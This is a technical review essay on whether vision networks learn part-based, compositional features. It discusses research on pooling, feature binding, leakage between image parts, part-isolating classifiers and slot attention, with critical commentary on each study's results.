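Research on larger vision networks started with convolutional ones, in which each filter responds to a particular local pattern anywhere in the image. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that filters in the higher layers were more likely to represent object parts or image regions than details such as colours and textures. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) built on this finding and tried to make every filter in a high layer represent one part or region, without labels for either.

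They divide the filters of a layer into K groups and add this penalty to the usual classification loss:

Loss = − Σₖ (similarity within group k) / (similarity between group k and all filters)

The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their response maps across the training images, plus one. The penalty is lowest when filters respond in the same places as others in their group and in different places from filters in other groups. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the filters with a standard clustering method.

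This objective rewards consistent filters, which are easier to name, but it doesn't specify which parts people distinguish. A bird's eye and beak usually appear together and close to each other, so one filter for the whole head satisfies the penalty as well as separate filters would. How finely the network divides the animal or face also depends on the number of groups, which Shen and colleagues set to 5 for birds and 16 for one collection of faces.

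In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared 13 existing classifiers on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 categories. Some were convolutional networks and others were transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine each patch's features with information from the others.

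Jiang and colleagues divided each photograph into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence when everything else was blurred. They then removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the confidence. A high count means that the network combines evidence from many places, so losing one square lowers its confidence only a little. They call this behaviour compositional. When the count is low, confidence drops sharply if a square is missing, although the network may have several alternative sets it can use.

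ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, averaged 297 such sets per image. Swin-T, a transformer, averaged 7,268, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, averaged 5,360. To find the cause, the researchers removed those features one by one. Making each feature depend on a smaller area of the image cut the count by about 40%. They then changed the normalisation, the step that rescales a network's features during processing:

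| Average number of sets per image | Layer normalisation | Group normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller areas | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T with smaller areas | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Batch normalisation rescales each feature channel separately, while layer and group normalisation rescale several channels together. Jiang and colleagues suggest that separate rescaling lets a few strong channels dominate the decision, and they found more dominant channels in the network with batch normalisation.

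The drop of nearly 80% in ConvNeXt-T's count appears to be real. Larger starting sets have more subsets, which could inflate the count, but the versions with layer and batch normalisation had the same average number of starting sets (9.31) and almost the same set size (6.56 and 6.50 squares). Changing the training signal had about as large an effect as changing the normalisation. In DeiT-S, another transformer, the count fell from 2,408 sets to 468 when training included imitating a convolutional network.

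These results are about how evidence adds up, not whether a person could name it. A network could sum hundreds of small cues that have no name and get a very high count.

### Recognising a whole from its arrangement

Doshi, Fel and colleagues, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested whether networks use the arrangement of an object's pieces. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. There are nine possible animals, so random guessing gets both right in about one pair in 81.

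The 86 networks scored from near chance to nearly human level, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted these scores poorly. ViT-B/16, a standard transformer trained on category labels, scored 23.6%. SigLIP, which uses the same type of network but learns from images with captions, scored 77.8%, despite slightly lower ImageNet accuracy (75.0% compared with 76.4%). DINOv2 networks, which learn from images without labels or captions, were also among the best.

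Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to objectives that relate small parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2, for instance, learns to give a small crop of an image the same output as the full view. Comparing SigLIP with the ordinary transformer doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because their training data also differ.

Architecture also had a clear effect. A transformer must encode each patch's position. Replacing the fixed position codes of the label-trained ViT-B/16 with rotary ones, which represent positions relative to one another, raised its score from 23.6% to 51.4%, closing about half the gap to SigLIP. Networks that can only use small neighbourhoods scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. A DINOv2 network's score fell sharply when the researchers limited each patch in its middle layers to information from at most one or two patches away.

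The features of a high-scoring network become less readable in its later layers. In the early layers, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar representations. By the last layer, sharing pieces made no difference, and only the animal mattered. A designer who wants to explain a decision by its parts therefore can't simply take the last layer of the best network, and the way a network pools its patches makes this harder still. The 16 pieces are arbitrary squares rather than parts such as ears or trunks, and Doshi and colleagues note that their test does not directly measure compositionality based on parts.

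### More images or more combinations?

Training data can matter through the number of images or the variety of combinations they contain. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained a ResNet-50 with labels for two properties, such as colour and shape, and tested it on combinations left out of training.

In one experiment, each of two properties had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. With four times as many images of the same three combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues conclude that quantity alone doesn't help. But this is the hardest possible case, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, the colour and shape labels always change together, and a model can't learn from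 any number of such images which label refers to which property. The impossibility theorem describes the same ambiguity for data without labels. The experiment shows that more images of the same combinations can't replace a greater variety of combinations, but a data set with a few more combinations might still benefit from more images.

The evidence for variety is stronger. As the share of combinations in the training data grew, the network went through three phases:

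| Share of combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Properties hard to read out, even with new labels | Near chance |
| About 25–75% | Properties readable, but only partly additive | About 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | Largely sums of one vector per property | Above 90% on most data sets |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network. They also show how much variety a network needs when it learns from scratch. Real datasets contain far fewer than three quarters of all combinations. LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, lacks most pairings of common adjectives and nouns, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

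The middle phase matters most for how much labelling is needed. In this phase, the features already contain both properties, and a simple classifier can read them out if its own training data cover every combination, but designers hope to avoid having to cover them all.

Additive features remove this burden. If the code of an image is a colour vector plus a shape vector, then

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

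and a classifier can handle blue squares without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are then enough to classify all the others correctly, provided that the vectors for the different values are as independent of one another as possible. This condition becomes hard to meet when a property has many values, because the representation has a limited number of dimensions.

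### Why new combinations favour perpendicular directions

A later paper by the same three researchers reverses the question and asks what a representation must look like if it already handles new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), they consider k properties with two values each, coded 0 and 1. The network that produces the representation stays fixed. Gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss trains a linear classifier for each property on some of the 2ᵏ combinations. The permitted training sets are either all sets with just over half the combinations (2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1), or all sets made up of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single property. The classifiers must meet three requirements:

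- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some point in the space of representations receives exactly those answers.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set, the classifiers are correct on all combinations.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give every image exactly the same probabilities.

The proposition states that the representation z of an image with values c₁, …, cₖ must then be a sum with one vector per property,

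z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

and that for any two different properties i and j, the vectors uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) and uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0) are perpendicular. In the same setting, the converse also holds: any representation of this form meets the requirements.

The proof relies on the known fact that, when a boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. Stability forces every training image to lie exactly at the edge of that margin, so changing an object's shape leaves the colour classifier's output unchanged. Changing the colour then shifts the representation by the same vector whatever the shape, and this vector points in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Because a change of shape doesn't affect the classifier's output, it must be perpendicular to the colour vector.

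The paper's title is stronger than its proposition, because stability requires identical probabilities and not just correct answers. Suppose that changing the colour moves the representation by (1, 0) and changing the shape moves it by (0.2, 1), so the two directions are about 79 degrees apart. Any three of the four combinations of colour and shape can form the training set. The widest-margin classifiers trained on any three name both properties of the fourth correctly, but their confidence depends on which three were used. If the shape vector is instead (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the colour vector, some of the classifiers get the fourth image wrong. Correct answers therefore require roughly perpendicular directions, and only exact stability requires exact right angles. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation.

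The proposition also does not lead to features that people can read. The rotated code for coloured shapes, whose two numbers are the sum and the difference of colour and shape, satisfies it perfectly. Changing the colour adds (1, 1), changing the shape adds (1, −1), and these two changes are perpendicular. A linear classifier can learn colour from this code and recognise it in any shape, but neither number alone represents colour. Finding the colour direction still normally requires labels.

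Existing vision models have partly additive representations. Uselis and colleagues examined the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captions, and the DINO family. A sum of one vector per property explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in their representations, compared with 12–42% for random baselines. The average cosine between the directions of different properties was 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network (0 means perpendicular). Models with more additive representations were also more accurate on new combinations of properties. This is a correlation across models that differ in size, data and objective, so it doesn't show that making a model's representation more additive would improve its accuracy.

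### The training task against the architecture

A cleaner way to compare the influences is to train one architecture on two tasks. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) does this with networks that predict the properties of molecules. Molecules have two natural factors, which atoms they contain and how those atoms are arranged in space. Steier removed from each network's representation everything that a linear formula could predict from the proportions of the elements and the number of atoms. His score is the share of variation in a further property that a linear model could explain from what remained.

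Some of the networks are equivariant, meaning part of their representation rotates with the molecule. This builds a fact about space into the architecture, which might make the arrangement of the atoms easier to read out. The table shows scores for the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between electron orbitals that depends strongly on this arrangement. All the networks in the table trained for 30 passes through the same collection of small molecules.

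| Architecture | Trained to predict the gap | Trained to predict total energy |
|---|---|---|
| PaiNN (equivariant) | 0.533 | 0.310 |
| MACE (equivariant) | 0.439 | 0.081 |
| SchNet (not equivariant) | not tested | 0.262 |

Training PaiNN on energy instead of the gap lowered its score by 0.223, while PaiNN and SchNet differed by only 0.048 when trained on the same task. Steier concludes that the training task matters more than the architecture. More varied data also helped. MACE, which was trained on energies and forces for a much more diverse set of structures, scored 0.364.

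The conclusion about equivariance is sound, since the equivariant MACE did worse than SchNet when both were trained on energy. The broader claim about architecture depends on which networks one compares. PaiNN and MACE, both trained on energy, differ by 0.229, slightly more than the effect of changing PaiNN's task. Even MACE's full representation predicted the gap poorly, so MACE may simply have learned little during training.

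The gap-trained PaiNN also did better partly because it was tested on the gap. Steier measured three other properties, and the energy-trained PaiNN scored higher on all three (for example, 0.248 against 0.188 for vibrational energy). The training task therefore makes some properties easier to read out and others harder, so a designer who wants a model to represent a particular concept has to know which tasks depend on it.

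## How does pooling affect whether a feature stands for its own part?

Most vision networks compute a feature vector for each region of an image, but a classifier usually needs one vector for the whole image or for a part such as a wing. Pooling merges the regional vectors into one. This can discard information about which properties belonged to the same object, even if every regional feature was clear. The features at a bird's wing may also contain information about its head before pooling, in which case the pooled "wing" feature doesn't stand for the wing alone.

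### Four pooling rules

Suppose a transformer has divided an image into n patches and computed a vector zᵢ for each one. There are four common ways to turn these into a single vector v:

- Average pooling: v = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ.
- Maximum pooling: vⱼ = maxᵢ zᵢⱼ, so each feature j takes its highest value in any patch.
- Class-token pooling: v = z_class. The class token is an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information from the patches through attention in every layer.
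- Attention pooling: v = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, with weights aᵢ = exp(q·zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(q·zₖ). The query q is a learned vector, and patches that match it get more weight.

In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) derived upper limits on how strongly a small change to the input can affect the pooled vector. For n patches, the limit for average pooling is √n times lower than for the class token, and the limit for maximum pooling is up to √n times higher. With 196 patches, √n is 14. They infer that average pooling suits tasks that depend on the whole scene, while more sensitive pooling rules suit tasks that depend on detail. However, a rule's actual sensitivity can be far below its upper limit.

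The table gives the accuracy of a small vision transformer on bird species and on kinds of places, such as kitchens or beaches. The attention rule here is more elaborate and uses a learned dictionary of vectors.

| | Average | Maximum | Class token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 71.5% | 56.8% | 77.5% | 64.8% |
| Places (MiniPlaces) | 56.9% | 51.3% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

No pooling rule was best on every task. The class token's lead on birds seems to depend on the network being designed to use one. In a second network, which had no class token, the last ordinary token gave 48.8% accuracy on birds, compared with 72.2% for average pooling. High accuracy doesn't show that features stand for their own parts, since a network can recognise a species from features that each describe the whole bird.

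### Which colour goes with which shape?

One image has a red square and a blue circle, and another has a red circle and a blue square. Each object fills one region, and each region has four features, in the order red, blue, square, circle. In the attention row, the query matches only red, so the red region gets a weight of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

| | Red square, blue circle | Red circle, blue square |
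|---|---|---|
| Regional vectors | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Maximum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Attention to red | (0.73, 0.27, 0.73, 0.27) | (0.73, 0.27, 0.27, 0.73) |

After average or maximum pooling, the two images have identical vectors, so no later layer can distinguish them. Attention pooling separates them, but its "square" feature is 0.73 for a red square and 0.27 for a blue one, so it no longer stands for squareness alone.

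The other remedy is to combine the properties within each region before pooling. Suppose each region computes max(0, red + square − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. The average of this feature is 0.5 in the first image and 0 in the second, and its maximum is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the network applies the same formula after pooling, it gets the same result for both images, because pooling has already removed the information about which properties belong together. However, using a separate feature for every pair greatly increases the number of features, since ten colours and ten shapes need 100 pair features instead of 20 single ones.

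*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) analyses the same problem in models such as CLIP, which encode an image and a caption separately and score the match by the inner product of the two vectors. Given a picture of a red car next to a blue dog, these models often fail to score the correct caption above one that swaps the colours. The two captions contain the same words, so if a caption's vector depends only on which words occur, both captions get the same vector and no image encoder can make the correct one score higher.

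Lo summarises the cause as "it is the code, not the pooling". His example of a better code gives every object and every attribute a long random list of +1s and −1s. To encode a red car, the model multiplies the lists for "red" and "car" entry by entry. It then adds the products for all the objects and rescales the total to length 1. Addition treats all objects alike, as average pooling does, but the total still preserves which attribute belongs to which object because each product depends on both lists.

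Lo measures success by the margin, which is the image's similarity to the correct caption minus its similarity to the swapped one. For k objects, this code's margin is close to 2/k, since a swap changes two of the k products. In simulations with lists of 4,096 entries, the margin was 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight.

The margin shrinks as more objects are pooled into one vector. It shrinks faster when descriptions are nested, as when a scene contains objects that contain parts. If every level combines b items, an ideal code built by repeated multiplication and addition has a margin of 2/bᴰ at depth D. In simulations with 512-entry vectors, the length used in smaller versions of CLIP, only two levels of pairwise nesting were clearly distinguishable from noise. Other kinds of encoder could avoid this limit.

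The product code also makes individual concepts hard to read. The product of "red" and "car" resembles neither list, so comparing the pooled vector with the list for "car" is almost useless for telling whether the scene contains a car. In Lo's simulations, the objects present in a scene outranked all the absent ones at most 1% of the time. Lo fixes this by adding the object's own list to each product. A network that has to track pairs and keep individual concepts readable therefore needs to store both the products and the individual concepts.

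Training gives a model little reason to learn such a code. Lo considers a simplified objective in which the model must prefer an image's own caption to one wrong caption. If one wrong caption in a thousand contains the same words as the right one, ignoring the pairing raises the loss by at most about 0.0007, provided the other captions are easy to reject. By comparison, a model that always guesses has a loss of 0.69. Lo also checked whether giving paraphrases similar vectors leaves too little room to separate swapped captions. In 18 existing text encoders, the separation was only 25–35% of the maximum possible under that constraint. NegCLIP, which trained on swapped captions as wrong answers, had the highest figure, but it also differed from the others in its data and in how much of the network the training changed.

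### What existing encoders do

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP already represents a scene roughly as a sum of objects. On one set of rendered images with two objects each, a sum of one vector per object explained 75% of the variation in the image vectors, compared with 47% for a random baseline. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, a simple classifier labeled the result as the edited scene in 94% of cases.

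That success rate alone would be weak evidence, because classifiers identified objects from the random baseline's unedited vectors with 90% accuracy on the same images. On a harder test, picking out the right scene from its reconstructed vector, CLIP succeeded 93% of the time and the baseline 25%.

CLIP's weakness lies in how it builds each object's vector from colour and shape. A small network given the colour and shape could not learn to predict the vector, which suggests that CLIP comes close to memorising each combination. Its image and caption encoders then share no rule for unfamiliar combinations, and their outputs don't match. Uselis and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes. When the training data covered enough combinations, these models learned to multiply colour and shape and handled new objects correctly. The results fit Lo's diagnosis, since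 CLIP and the small transformers both represented a scene as a sum of object vectors and differed only in how they encoded each object.

The order of the steps matters for text as well. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors to identify language models' false answers from the models' internal vectors for each answer token. They compared pooling these vectors directly with passing each one through a small shared network before pooling. They tested three language models on four sets of questions and scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random false answer above a random correct one.

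Maximum pooling did worse than average pooling in nine of the twelve settings when applied directly, but better in all twelve when the shared network came first. In one setting, the network raised maximum pooling's score from 0.880 to 0.937, while average pooling stayed almost unchanged (0.913 and 0.911). Fujikawa and Sato suggest that maximum pooling needs features that each respond to a useful pattern within one token. Taking the maximum of raw features first can combine numbers that never occurred together in one token, such as "red" from one object and "square" from another. These results don't show whether a person could name the learned patterns, because the only training signal was whether the answer was false.

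### Features that describe their neighbours

The binding example depends on the assumption that a region's features describe only that region. In a transformer, this assumption can fail well before pooling because attention mixes information across patches in every layer.

Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, tested nine image encoders on photographs with a main object and a secondary one, such as a cat or dog with a chair, bench, bed or couch. They balanced the combinations so that the identity of one object gave no clue to the other, then trained linear classifiers to name each object from different tokens. Even so, tokens located on one object also identified the other far more often than chance.

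Convolutional networks, where information travels only between neighbouring locations, leaked somewhat less information across the image. Using last-layer features, the classifiers identified the main object from a random transformer token 84% of the time, compared with 72% from a random location in a convolutional version of CLIP. The gap was smaller when the classifiers used one object's features to identify the other. They identified the main object 88% of the time with the transformer and 80% with the convolutional network, and the secondary object 60% and 59% of the time, respectively.

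The class token had a different weakness. In BLIP, a model trained to describe images in words, it identified the main object about as well as the average of that object's own tokens (91% and 92%), but its accuracy on the secondary object was only 66%, compared with 81% for that object's own tokens. A class token tends to encode what was useful for its training task, and captions often leave out secondary objects. However, the class token of a larger CLIP model did better than the object tokens.

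### Leakage between parts of one object

For readable features, leakage within an object is the harder problem, because many concepts belong to a part. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured it by comparing two ways to obtain a vector for a part from the same network and the same part mask, a map of the patches that belong to the part:

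- Late masking runs the whole image through the network and then averages the final features of the patches inside the mask. Many part-based models work this way.
- Early masking restricts attention from the first layer onwards. Each part gets its own copy of the class token, and patches can exchange information only with patches of the same part.

Both methods can highlight exactly the same wing, but only early masking ensures that the wing's vector contains no information from the head's pixels.

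For each part found in the images, Aniraj and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict all the part-related attributes from that part's vector. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it ranks images with an attribute above images without it. The part-specificity score for a true part g, such as the head, is

PS(g) = average mAP on g's attributes using vectors from g − average mAP on the same attributes using vectors from other parts

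and the overall score is the average over all parts. A score near zero means that the wing's vector reveals the beak's shape about as well as the head's vector does.

A low score can also come from correlations between parts. If birds with blue heads usually have blue wings, a wing helps to predict head colour even without leakage. The score under early masking shows how much of the overlap comes from such correlations, so the gap between the scores under the two kinds of masking is the evidence of leakage. The table shows results for four of the networks tested, on CUB's birds and on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces.

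| Part specificity | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| DenseSSL (designed for local features) | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |

On faces, every network scores several times higher with early masking. On birds the gap is smaller, and for MAE it is slight. Aniraj and colleagues point out that the colours of a bird's parts are strongly correlated, while wearing a hat has little to do with smiling. The higher scores are hard to explain by general damage to the features, which early masking might cause because these networks never trained on isolated parts. Such damage would lower both terms of the score and tend to shrink the difference between them, but the difference grew.

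"Metonymy", in the title, means using one thing to stand for something related to it, as "the crown" stands for the monarchy. With late masking, a wing's features stand for the whole bird. Concept bottleneck models can have the same problem when they use such features to identify concepts, and so can prototype networks, which compare image regions with stored examples.

This matters in medical imaging, where a model might detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Aniraj and colleagues took chest x-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormal regions, and counted how often the part that most strongly predicted a condition overlapped the outline. For a network pretrained on chest x-rays, this rate rose from 53% with late masking to 62% with early masking. For collapsed lungs, it rose from 40% to 90%, but all the published scores for that condition are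 multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test included about ten images of it.

### Penalising the gap

An earlier project tried to train this kind of leakage away. Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, call a network's features compositional if

φ(m·X) = p(m)·φ(X)

where X is the image, m the mask of an object, φ the network up to some layer, and p(m) the mask shrunk to the size of that layer. The left side masks the image and then computes features. The right side computes features from the whole image and then masks them. The equation therefore requires early and late masking to give the same result.

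Two copies of a convolutional network shared weights during training. One received the whole scene, and the other received a single object on a blank background. The training loss added to the usual classification loss a penalty that grew with the squared difference between the two copies' features, excluding locations where other objects stood. Training took only about 50% longer than usual.

The equation can't hold for every mask, because φ would then have to return the image unchanged. Someone has to decide which regions count as units. Stone and colleagues used the object outlines people had drawn for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so their penalty depended on costly labelling.

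On 20 categories of objects, the network trained with the penalty had a mean average precision of 0.660, compared with 0.389 for the best ordinary network, which had also trained on the isolated objects. When the researchers pasted objects into unrelated scenes, the scores fell to 0.256 and 0.144, a loss of about 60% for both networks. The penalty greatly improved recognition but barely reduced the proportional loss in unfamiliar scenes, which should have been smaller if the features were independent of their surroundings. The networks were trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over to today's pretrained transformers.

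### Building the isolation in

Aniraj and colleagues instead enforce early masking through a two-stage architecture:

1. A frozen pretrained transformer processes the whole image, and a small trainable module divides the patches into parts.
2. A second transformer processes each part separately and predicts every attribute from every part. For each attribute, the model weights the parts' scores by a softmax, so the most confident part dominates.

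Both stages train together on the attribute labels, so the first stage has to learn better masks from the second stage's errors. Soft masks, which assign each patch partly to several parts, make this easy but let information leak between parts. Hard masks prevent the leak, but training can then only shrink a part, because patches outside the mask don't affect the prediction. A straight-through estimator uses hard masks to compute the prediction and soft ones to compute the weight updates, so a mask can grow towards useful patches without leaking information.

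The table shows how often the most predictive part overlapped the outlined abnormality on chest x-rays.

| Model | Overlap |
|---|---|
| One stage, late masking | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 0.76 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the rise to 0.76 to strict isolation, but hard masks isolate the parts just as strictly and scored slightly below the one-stage model, so much of the improvement must come from how the masks are learned. Mask size may also contribute. Any overlap counts as a success, so the straight-through masks, which were the largest, would hit the right region by chance more often. With frozen networks the rise was smaller, from 0.53 to 0.62, but the comparison is cleaner because early and late masking used the same kind of part masks.

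Isolation roughly doubles the computation. On one graphics card, the model processed 143 images per second instead of 310, and the number of operations per image rose from 17.2 to 37.8 billion. It can also lower the accuracy of attribute predictions:

| | Birds (mAP, %) | Faces (mAP, %) | Chest x-rays (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated parts only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
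| Sum of both stages' scores | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Adding the two stages' scores more than recovers the lost accuracy, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users need not choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage's features draw on the whole image, so the combined prediction can again depend on information leaked from elsewhere in the image. A user who needs to know that a diagnosis was based on the right region has to use the isolated stage alone, which scores 81.0% instead of 87.6%.

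The method also still needs concept labels for every training image: 312 attributes for birds, 40 for faces and, for x-rays, 14 observations taken from radiologists' written reports. The model learns to locate these concepts without training on outlines of parts or abnormalities. Key points on birds and faces, and radiologists' outlines on x-rays, are used only to evaluate the result.

Those labels also seem to shape the parts. Aniraj and colleagues compared the discovered parts with annotated key points using the adjusted Rand index, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On birds, their model scored 74. PDiscoFormer, which learns parts while classifying species, scored 48, and a method that learns parts by reconstructing hidden patches scored 45. They argue that labels about wings and heads lead the model to divide birds into wings and heads, whereas other tasks don't require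 that division. The test favours their model somewhat, because they merged the key points into groups that match the attribute labels. But the one-stage version with the same labels scored only 50, so the higher score seems to have required both the labels and isolation.

### Isolated parts and explicit pairs

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) presents a later model that uses no attribute or part labels. The researchers first tested how much existing part-based classifiers depend on leakage. When the network had to encode each part alone, PDiscoFormer's accuracy on birds fell by 33 percentage points, and some prototype networks lost more. Part of such a fall could come from the unfamiliar input, so they retrained the last layers on isolated parts, which recovered only some of the lost accuracy. When they painted over a part with a uniform colour, existing models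 still assigned that part 75–95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into six parts and encodes each one separately, with positions measured from the part's own centre. Strict isolation would lose any evidence that depends on two parts together, such as a dark head on a pale body. The model therefore also encodes each of the 15 pairs of parts. The score for a class c is

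score(c) = Σₖ (term for part k) + Σᵤᵥ (term for the pair u, v)

and each term measures how closely the part or pair resembles a learned prototype for that class. Like the pair feature for "red and square", a pair term can represent a combination, but it leaves the terms for the single parts unchanged. When the researchers painted over a part, its term kept only 3% of its evidence. The model's terms also predicted the effect of removing a part far better than those of its competitors, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34.

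Across 11 benchmarks, IsoPartFormer was more accurate than the average of the leaky models. However, its main version uses a much larger transformer than the standard-size one Tomczyk and colleagues use to compare it with competitors. IsoPartFormer finds parts by grouping the features of a self-supervised network and learns its prototypes from class labels alone.

Its guarantee covers the pixels inside each part, but not how those pixels are chosen. As in the two-stage model, a network that processes the whole image draws the boundaries, so a part's outline could still carry some information from outside the part. The guarantee also doesn't separate a part's properties. A wing's term is a single similarity score that can mix colour, pattern and shape, so a person can tell that the wing counted towards the decision, but not which of its properties did.

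## Do object slots and sparse codes yield human concepts without labels?

Part-based classifiers such as IsoPartFormer need a separate step to divide the image before they encode the pieces. Slot attention builds this division into the network by making a few vectors, called slots, compete for regions of the image. Sparse autoencoders instead constrain a representation by allowing only a few features to be active at once. Both can learn without labels, and people can often name the resulting units after looking at examples, but those units may still not match concepts people already use.

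### How slots compete

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, start from a convolutional network that computes a feature vector for each location in the image. The slots then divide up the locations as follows:

1. Draw K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network has learned.
2. Compute a match score between every location i and every slot j, by taking the inner product of learned projections of the two vectors. Call it mᵢⱼ.
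3. At each location, convert the scores into shares that add up to one across the slots: shareᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ).
4. For each slot, average the features of all locations, weighted by the slot's shares, and use the result to update the slot.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, normally three times in all.

The slots compete in step 3, where their shares of each location add up to one. If two slots score 2 and 0 at a location, they receive shares of 88% and 12%, and one can gain only what the other loses. In the attention pooling described earlier, each query's weights add up to one across the patches, so two queries can both put most of their weight on the same patch.

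The network learns without labels by reconstructing its input. A decoder decodes each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to their masks. The training loss measures the difference between the result and the original image.

On three collections of synthetic scenes, the method grouped pixels by object almost perfectly. Its adjusted Rand index, excluding background pixels, was 98.8 for rendered solids, 91.3 for flat shapes and 99.5 for Tetris-like blocks (with one outlier excluded). When Locatello and colleagues replaced the competition with an ordinary network that output a fixed list of slots, the scores fell to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

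All slots start from the same distribution and share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object. This helps the network handle more objects than it saw in training, but it also means that a person can't permanently label slot 3 "cube", because it may hold a sphere in another image.

### Slots on photographs

Grouping similar pixels comes close to finding the objects in a scene of plainly coloured shapes, but it can fail in a photograph, where a person's face, hair and shirt may have little in common as pixels. *Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning* (2024) reports that reconstructing pixels is too weak a training signal for real scenes and that the slots tend to degenerate. DINOSAUR, a widely used successor, therefore reconstructs the features of a pretrained self-supervised network instead of pixels, as the overview in *QASA*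 (2026) explains. This still requires no labels, but much of the knowledge about objects now comes from the pretrained network.

The designer also has to choose the number of slots, which affects what counts as a unit. *HSA* (2026) compares its method with five earlier ones at three levels of detail: foreground and background, categories of object, and individual objects. On everyday photographs, each earlier method had to be trained separately with 2, 6 and 11 slots. HSA learns the three levels together, but it uses category masks for 10% of its training images.

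Competition between slots can fail altogether when several sources contribute to the same measurements. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) shows that all the slots may then attend to the strongest source. Their attention shares at each location still add up to one, but this doesn't force them to represent different sources.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares slot methods with HQES and SAM (Segment Anything), two segmentation models trained on object masks. The test scenes place realistic scanned objects on detailed backgrounds, with 3–10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11–23 in MOVi-E. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for object pixels and the mean best overlap, which also reflects how tightly the masks fit.

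| | MOVi-C: Rand index | MOVi-C: overlap | MOVi-E: Rand index | MOVi-E: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (masks) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (masks) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES more than doubled the best slot method's overlap on the crowded scenes, although it had not trained on either data set and the fine-tuned DINOSAUR had. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the goal of separating objects has largely been achieved. That is fair for a designer who needs separate objects, but the result doesn't show that a network can find objects unaided. HQES learned from 151,000 images with masks, including the outlines that people drew for COCO. It doesn't predict what kind of object each mask contains, but it still learned from those masks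 what people treat as one thing.

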